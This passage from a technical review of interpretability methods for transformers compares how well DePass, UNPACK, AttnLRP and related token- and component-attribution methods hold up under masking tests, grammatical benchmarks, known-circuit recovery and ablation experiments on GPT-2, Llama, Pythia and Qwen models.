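Hong and colleagues tested DePass on prompts whose answers depend on specific earlier words. One set, Known_1000, contains factual statements to complete, such as "Audible.com is owned by". The other uses indirect object identification, the task with two names. They compared DePass with three gradient methods (Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over several baselines) and three attention methods (the average over layers, the last layer and rollout), but again left out LRP.

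On Llama 2 13B, DePass had substantially higher comprehensiveness than all six other methods on both sets. Sufficiency was similar for all methods, though the attention methods did slightly better. Hong and colleagues think this is because attention-based rankings preserve the broad structure of the sentence. They report similar results for smaller Llama models and two Qwen 2 models.

One example shows why the attention methods had trouble finding the important words. For the prompt "The capital of France is" and the answer "Paris", DePass gave "capital" a score of 8.94, "France" 5.06 and no other token more than 1.20. Rollout gave 0.35 to the start-of-text marker and 0.13 to every word, so its ranking of the words depends on differences too small to appear in the rounded scores.

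Hong and colleagues give detailed figures only for versions of DePass on Llama 2 7B, and these show a problem with sufficiency. When they kept the top 90% of tokens and removed the rest, the answer's probability still changed by 43.5%. The prompts are so short that this removes at most one or two tokens, which DePass had ranked as the least important. But removing "by" from "Audible.com is owned by" leaves a phrase that needs a different kind of continuation, even though "by" gives little information about the owner. Sufficiency on these prompts seems to measure whether the sentence still works grammatically as well as whether the ranking found the right facts.

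The same figures are awkward for the other decompositions. One of the variants divides each neuron's output linearly, which appears to be the proportional rule that the tensor and DecompX use:

| Tokens removed | Softmax rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 80.8% | 59.4% |
| Bottom 10% | 43.5% | 71.6% |
| Top 20% | 87.1% | 66.8% |
| Bottom 20% | 56.8% | 80.7% |

With the linear rule, removing the lowest-ranked tokens changed the probability more than removing the highest-ranked ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking is worse than its reverse, because Hong and colleagues' published formula takes the absolute value of the change, so a rise in probability counts the same as a fall. If removing a token raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the change is 100%, whereas a fall from 0.2 to 0.05 is a change of 75%. The linear rule can give a token a strongly negative score,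 which places it at the bottom of the ranking and predicts that removing it will raise the probability. The published averages don't separate rises from falls, so we can't tell how much of the 71.6% is evidence against the linear rule. Atad and colleagues' probability measure has the same ambiguity.

Another experiment by Hong and colleagues avoids this problem because it counts a more accurate answer as success. They put a false statement before a question and trained classifiers to recognize untruthful hidden vectors. An earlier method, TACS, removes the tokens whose own vectors look untruthful. DePass instead traces those vectors back to the input tokens that contributed most to them and removes the same number of tokens.

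On factual questions from the CounterFact dataset, Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.6% correctly without the false statement and 3.3% with it. Removing tokens with TACS raised accuracy to 16.0%, while removing them with DePass raised it to 59.2%. Across six models and two datasets, DePass did better than TACS in ten of twelve cases. Both exceptions occurred with Qwen 2 models on multiple-choice questions, where TACS scored 60.1% and 68.4%, compared with 51.9% and 64.9% for DePass.

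This is more convincing than a fall in probability, because damaging a prompt can easily make an answer less likely but will rarely make it correct. However, the comparison doesn't include any other attribution method that could have traced the untruthful vectors back to the input, so it doesn't show that DePass's particular rules were necessary.

### Four methods on GPT-2

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between a decomposition and LRP, using GPT-2 small and 300 sentences of 8 to 45 tokens. They masked tokens by setting their input vectors to zero, in both orders, and measured the area between the two probability curves:

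| Method | Area between the curves | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| LRP with frozen attention (CP-LRP) | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | 49% |

All four methods clearly beat chance. The gap of 0.001 between UNPACK and Information Flow Routes is too small to rank them, especially because Chen and colleagues give no error estimates. They claim only that UNPACK passes the same test as methods designed for scoring tokens.

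The near tie is surprising, because Information Flow Routes has no negative scores and gives the same ranking whichever next token we ask about. A signed method should have an advantage here because it can rank the tokens that oppose the prediction at the bottom, and masking those first should raise the probability and widen the area. Either opposing tokens had little influence in these sentences, or the signed methods didn't identify them well. In both cases, the test mainly shows which tokens affect the prediction, not in which direction.

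The result for CP-LRP is also relevant to the tensor, because the tensor's class-projected scores match those of CP-LRP when both methods freeze the same quantities. CP-LRP came last of the four methods in this test, though still well above chance. You and colleagues found the opposite order for BERT on short reviews. The two studies differ in the model, the task and the way they remove tokens, so neither order can be assumed to hold generally.

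### What the mask does to the model

Masking is meant to remove a token's information, but a model that has never seen a zero vector in the middle of a sentence may also respond to the unfamiliar input itself. Comparing the two orders of masking partly corrects for this, because the curves are compared at the same number of masked tokens, so any damage that depends only on that number cancels. It doesn't correct for damage that depends on which token is missing, such as the loss of "by". Researchers could also train the model further on randomly masked texts to make the gaps familiar, but the test would then apply to the retrained model instead of the original.

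The kind of mask can even reverse a token's effect. In the two-token head from the beginning, the output is 11 and the first token contributes 4. Suppose that both tokens have an attention score of 2, which gives each a weight of one half:

| Treatment of the first token | Weight on the second token | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 0.50 | 11 |
| Value vector set to zero | 0.50 | 7 |
| Input vector set to zero | 0.88 | 12.3 |
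| Deleted | 1.00 | 14 |

Setting only the value vector to zero lowers the output by exactly the token's contribution. Setting the whole input vector to zero also lowers the token's attention score to 0, so most of the weight moves to the second token and the output rises. Chen and colleagues set input vectors to zero and keep every token's position. Hong and colleagues delete the tokens and join the rest into a new prompt, which also shifts the positions of the remaining tokens. A method could therefore do well under one protocol and badly under the other, even if the scores it gives the tokens stay the same.

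### Correcting the readout and the target

Chen and colleagues changed the standard protocol for AttnLRP in ways that considerably affect the results. In ordinary text, about two thirds of the model's top predictions were line breaks and punctuation marks, which GPT-2 tends to predict when it has little information. Masking tokens makes these predictions more likely, so even a perfect ranking of the tokens would score badly. They therefore kept only sentences for which the model predicted a content word with a probability of at least 10%. They also left the start-of-text marker out of the ranking and never masked it. These changes make the test more meaningful, but the results apply only to fairly confident predictions.

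They also measured probabilities, whereas the original protocol used the target's raw logit. A token's logit can rise while its probability falls, if the other logits rise more. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and masking raises the target's logit from −100 to −98 and the other token's from −105 to −95. The target's probability then falls from 99% to 5%.

Raw logits also distort the scores. GPT-2's are around −100, so most of what LRP divides among the tokens is an arbitrary offset. When Chen and colleagues gave AttnLRP the raw logit, its scores had a negative sum in 99.5% of cases, and its ranking beat the reverse order in only 6% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They then subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary before running any of the methods, and AttnLRP beat the reverse order on 99% of the sentences. Without this correction, AttnLRP would have done far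 worse than a random ranking because of the offset, rather than because of how it passes relevance through the layers.

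## Tests against ablations, known circuits and known answers

The results of masking tests depend on how researchers hide the tokens and what they measure afterwards. Instead of masking tokens in order of their scores, researchers can compare the scores with the words that should matter grammatically, apply a decomposition to new prompts, or switch off parts of the model and check whether the scores predicted how much the output got worse.

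### Subjects and verbs

After "The letters from my brother", the verb should be plural because "letters" is plural, even though "brother" is nearer. An explanation of why a model prefers "are" to "is" should therefore attribute the preference to "letters". Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of 29,000 cases like this from natural text, using a grammar parser to find each verb's subject and discarding invalid and trivial cases. They used each method to explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and evaluated only the cases where the model preferred the correct form.

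An earlier benchmark for ALTI-Logit labeled the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, even when it belonged to another verb. Correcting these labels raised ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank (1 if the subject ranks first, one half if it ranks second, and so on) on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

Besides reciprocal rank, Arras and colleagues used three measures. Suppose a method gives "letters" 3, "from" 1, "brother" −1 and the other two words 0. The subject is among the top two tokens, which counts as a hit. It holds three quarters of the positive relevance. The last measure expects a positive score for the subject and zero or less for everything else, so four of the five words are correct. The table shows how often each method placed the subject among the top two tokens:

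| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 87% | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| LRP with frozen attention | 69% | 56% | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 64% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Size of the gradient | 78% | 56% | 59% | 58% | 28% | 28% |
| Gradient × Input | 29% | 21% | 26% | 32% | 37% | 38% |
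| Random scores | 8% | 8% | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, where it also led on reciprocal rank and the share of positive relevance. ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 by the two ranking measures, though LRP put slightly more of its positive relevance on the subject. On BERT-base, the size of the gradient tied with AttnLRP in the table and scored higher on reciprocal rank (0.718 against 0.705), so a decomposition isn't always better than a plain gradient. Arras and colleagues don't know why the order changes between model families. In their Llama examples, ALTI-Logit also gave a lot of relevance to the start-of-text marker, which may have lowered its ranking.

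The row for LRP with frozen attention comes closest to testing the tensor's class-projected scores. Freezing the attention weights helped on GPT-2 and hurt on BERT and Llama. In the masking tests, by contrast, freezing helped on BERT with short reviews and hurt on GPT-2 small. Model family alone therefore can't account for which version of LRP does better.

The measure based on signs was useless, as every decomposition scored below the 50% expected from random signs. The size of the gradient is never negative, so it gets every word outside the subject wrong. Its 4% score on BERT is the subject's share of the tokens. Arras and colleagues conclude that words outside the subject needn't have negative relevance. This seems right, since a word like "many" can also be good evidence for a plural verb.

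The other measures also assume that the model relies on the subject. In "The letters from my brothers", a model that follows the nearest noun would still choose the right verb form. The benchmark would then count a faithful explanation as a mistake, because it would attribute the choice to "brothers". Sentences with a nearer noun of the opposite number are better evidence, because a model that followed that noun would choose the wrong form and be excluded from the evaluation.

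### New examples of a relation

Atad and colleagues also tested whether tensors from some prompts predict the outputs for others, using relations such as the one between an occupation and a workplace ("teacher" and "school", "doctor" and "hospital"). For each relation they took three training prompts $X_1, X_2, X_3$, averaged their tensors and biases, and applied the average to a new prompt $X$:

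$$\widetilde F(X) = \frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(\mathcal{T}_{X_i}\,\mathrm{vec}(X) + b_{X_i}\right)$$

The prediction counts as correct if its top answer matches that of the model, Pythia-1B, even if that answer is false. This approach was compared with a 2024 method by Evan Hernandez and colleagues, which builds a linear map from the Jacobian of the model's prediction with respect to the subject's vector.

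The averaged tensor was more accurate on most relations, over six splits into training and test examples. On some relations, including the one between occupations and ages, both methods did little better than random guessing. Atad and colleagues attribute this to the limits of describing the model with linear maps of its input.

This is better evidence than their error bound that the tensor can be used beyond a single prompt. But the test is fairly easy. All prompts for a relation have the same number of tokens and similar wording, so the attention weights may hardly change when one occupation replaces another. The test set also includes only cases in which the correct answer was among the model's top 20 tokens. The comparison applied Hernandez and colleagues' method to the input vectors so that both methods started from the same place, but they designed it mainly for hidden vectors in the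 middle of a model.

### Removing components

Researchers can compare scores for heads and feed-forward layers directly with the damage from an ablation, which removes a component's output or replaces it with something else. Chen and colleagues did this for UNPACK's interaction scores, which estimate how strongly one component affects later ones. When the later component is an attention head, the interaction score is the standard deviation, across source positions, of what the earlier component adds to the head's attention scores. This ignores any amount added equally at every position, which would leave the attention weights unchanged. When the later component is a feed-forward layer, the interaction score is the length of the vector that the earlier component adds to the neurons' inputs.

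They summed these scores for each component over 1,000 sentences. They then subtracted the component's output from the input of every later attention layer, or of every later feed-forward layer, and measured the change in perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction error) on other sentences. They repeated this in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within a layer, the average rank correlation between score and change in perplexity was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward layers.

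These correlations are high, but each layer's figure comes from only five components, chosen to cover the range of scores. With five items, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, and choosing components with widely different scores makes such swaps less likely. The interaction scores come directly from the forward pass, before UNPACK divides any credit, so the result supports the scores but not the later steps, such as the equal division among keys, queries and values.

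Jantsch and colleagues scored how much each of the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B contributed to a particular answer on 200 prompts from the task with two names. They then measured each head's causal effect by activation patching, which overwrites a head's output and reruns the rest of the model. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the effects, and 14 heads ranked in the top 20 on both measures. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no causal effect and their order was mostly noise. Among the heads that did have an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and every score had the same sign as the effect.

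In a second test, Jantsch and colleagues restored heads and neurons in order of their scores while keeping the rest at zero, and also removed them in that order. On factual prompts, their method had a combined score of 123.5, and the best competitor, which ranks attention heads by the size of their activations, had 92.8. The score can exceed 100 because a partly restored model may give the answer a higher probability than the full model, where some components lower that probability. On the task with two names, ranking by activation size scored higher, at 92.9 against 86.9. Jantsch and colleagues point out that their own ranking placed the most helpful components much earlier, and that restoring components in this order raised the answer's probability above 140% of its original value before later components lowered it again.

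Hong and colleagues ran similar tests for DePass on Llama 2 7B. Removing the heads or neurons that DePass ranked highest lowered accuracy more than removing those chosen by activation size or by activation times gradient. Removing the components it ranked lowest did less harm.

### Recovering a known circuit

A stricter check is whether a method finds the right connections between components. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used path patching to work out a circuit of 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses for the task with two names. Path patching replaces the signal on one connection with its value from a different prompt and measures the effect.

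In the sentence "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. They pass this information through the values of inhibition heads, which change the queries of name movers. The name movers then attend less to "Tom" and copy "Anna" to the output. Some of the heads that detect the repetition are induction heads, whose keys receive information from heads that attend to the previous token.

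Chen and colleagues started UNPACK at the receiving end of each connection on 100 prompts and ranked the earlier heads that fed into it. The table gives the median rank of the best-placed head from the expected group:

| Connection | Branch | Rank without layer 0 | Found | Rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition heads to name movers | Query | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads to inhibition heads | Value | 1 | 95% | 1 |
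| Induction heads to inhibition heads | Value | 2 | 96% | 5 |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | Key | 3 | 98% | 7 |

"Found" is the share of cases in which a head from the group appeared at all, again excluding layer 0, the model's first layer. The rankings also differ between branches, which a single score for each head couldn't have shown. The inhibition heads ranked first among inputs to the name movers' queries, but only tenth among inputs to their keys, where they appeared in less than half the cases.

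Results were weaker for a second circuit, which helps GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each of four published claims about this circuit, UNPACK ranked at least one component from the expected group in the top four when layer 0 was excluded. With layer 0 included, the highest-ranked component fell to about tenth place in three of the four groups. Rating a group by its best member also hides members that ranked low. According to one claim, a certain feed-forward layer depends on six heads, but the lowest-ranked of these was 31st even without layer 0.

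For the task with two names, the known circuit also predicts what the token scores should look like. The second "Tom" triggers the suppression of its own name, so it should get much less credit for the answer "Tom" than a name normally gets for predicting itself. Chen and colleagues measured the normal amount on control prompts in which three different names appear and none repeats. If $c$ is the credit a name gets there for predicting itself, $p$ the credit the same position gets for an unrelated name, and $s$ the credit of the repeated name for its own name, then

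$$E = \frac{c - s}{c - p}$$

is 0 if the repeated name keeps all its normal credit and 1 if it gets no more than its position would earn anyway. $E$ was 1.09 for UNPACK, 0.89 for AttnLRP and 0.67 for LRP with frozen attention. The order fits the mechanism, which works by changing where the name movers attend. Frozen weights already reflect the reduced attention to "Tom", but they don't give negative credit to the token that caused the reduction. Chen and colleagues caution that a higher $E$ doesn't make a method better, since nobody knows the correct value.

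### Components that contribute to every prompt

Layer-0 components ranked above several of the circuit's heads. To find out why, Chen and colleagues compared the original prompts with the controls, which have no repeated name. Circuit heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared in the relevant branch 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls. The strongest heads outside the circuit appeared at most 19 points less often, and layer-0 components appeared almost as often as before. They conclude that layer-0 components act like a bias term and contribute whether or not the task is present.

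This doesn't mean that the model could do without them. Suppose component A adds 5 to a logit on both the task prompt and the control, while component B adds 2 on the task prompt and nothing on the control. If nothing else in the model changes, the two kinds of intervention give different results:

| Component | Contribution on the task prompt | Fall when set to zero | Fall when replaced with its control value |
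|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Path patching replaces activations, so it isolates what is specific to the task and measures no causal effect for A. Setting A to zero would remove something the model needs for almost any text. The Pythia experiments did remove components completely, and cutting early layers off from the feed-forward layers caused the most damage. So part of the disagreement between contribution and causal effect comes from whether the intervention replaces a component or removes it.

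Comparing against control prompts can also hide components that matter for the task. Two of the known duplicate-token heads are in layer 0, and they appeared in every case, with or without a repeated name. One head's share of the credit entering the inhibition heads was 12.1% on the task prompts and 9.1% on the controls, and the other's was 10.8% and 14.7%. The share of a duplicate-token head in layer 3 fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. A head can presumably write different information on the two prompts while contributing a similar amount, and comparing amounts would miss the change. The method also requires suitable controls, and Chen and colleagues had none for the circuit that compares years.

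### Compensation after an ablation

Contribution and causal effect can also differ because the rest of the model reacts to an ablation. Suppose component A adds 3 to a logit and a later component B adds 1. If B responds more strongly without A's signal, ablating A may raise B's contribution to 2.5. The logit then falls by 1.5, from 4 to 2.5, which is half of A's contribution. In the frozen forward pass, B would still add 1 and the logit would fall by the full 3.

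Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured the size of this gap in a model that he trained with the architecture of GPT-2 small. He calculated the direct contribution of every neuron and every channel of every attention head to the predicted token. He then removed the largest contributors at the position of the prediction and ran the model again:

| Components removed | Actual fall in the logit, divided by their total contribution |
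|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.47 |

The contributions were about twice as large as the effect of removing the components. Oskin attributes the difference to the remaining components, which change what they compute once the others are removed. McGrath and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda, had already reported such self-repair.

Some of the shortfall may arise because removing components makes the final vector shorter, so the last normalization divides by a smaller number and scales up what remains. Suppose the final vector's dot product with the readout vector is 120 and the divisor is 10, which gives a logit of 12. Removing components that contributed 4 to the logit lowers the dot product to 80. If the divisor also drops to 9, the new logit is 8.9, so it falls by 3.1 instead of 4, even though no component has compensated. Oskin recognizes this problem and recommends measuring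 the target's lead over its strongest competitor, but the ratios in the table use the target's raw logit. On the released GPT-2, the same calculation gives negative ratios.

The method ranked components more reliably than it estimated the sizes of their contributions. Removing the top 128 of about 46,000 components changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 random components changed at most 5% of predictions. When components were removed in ranked order, the median number needed to change a prediction was 13.

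However, the largest contributors usually aren't enough to produce the answer by themselves. Oskin searched for small sets of components that still produced the same token with everything else at that position set to zero, and the median size was eight. When he kept the eight largest contributors instead, they produced the token in only 7% of cases. A component near the output may contribute a lot only because earlier components supply its input, and it stops contributing when they are removed. One prediction can also have several sufficient sets. When he started the search from random components, a fifth of the resulting sets shared no components with the original ones.

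These measurements also show a limit of the correlations in the earlier tests, which would be 1 even if every contribution were twice the causal effect. A high correlation therefore supports using contributions to rank components, but it doesn't mean that removing a component with a contribution of 3 will lower the logit by 3.

### When the difference matters

Defenders of decomposition can reply that contribution describes how the model produced its output, while causal effect describes what the model would have done under an intervention. Chen and colleagues take this view and say that contribution analysis complements intervention but doesn't replace it.

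The reply is good enough for describing a single run, for instance to find out which heads carried a name from the prompt to the answer. It also justifies using contributions to choose which components to test, because one or two passes can score thousands of them, while patching needs a separate run for each. But if a model rejects a loan application and the applicant asks whether it would have been accepted without the postcode, the postcode's contribution doesn't answer the question, which is about causal effect. The reply also gives no way to decide which of two complete decompositions is right, since both are meant to describe the same run.

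People who use contributions to decide what to change in a prompt can check the result directly, as Hong and colleagues did in their experiment with false statements. On CounterFact, Llama 2 7B answered 57.5% of questions correctly without a false statement and 10.2% with one. Removing words chosen by TACS, which judges each token by its own hidden vector, raised accuracy to 25.7%. Removing words chosen by DePass raised it to 43.1%, recovering 70% of the lost accuracy.

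Across the six models, DePass recovered between 54% and 98% of the lost accuracy on CounterFact, but only 23% to 59% on the multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA. The 23% was for Qwen 2 1.5B, on which TACS recovered 56%, so in that case tracing the untruthful vectors back to the input led to a worse choice of words than judging each token at its own position.
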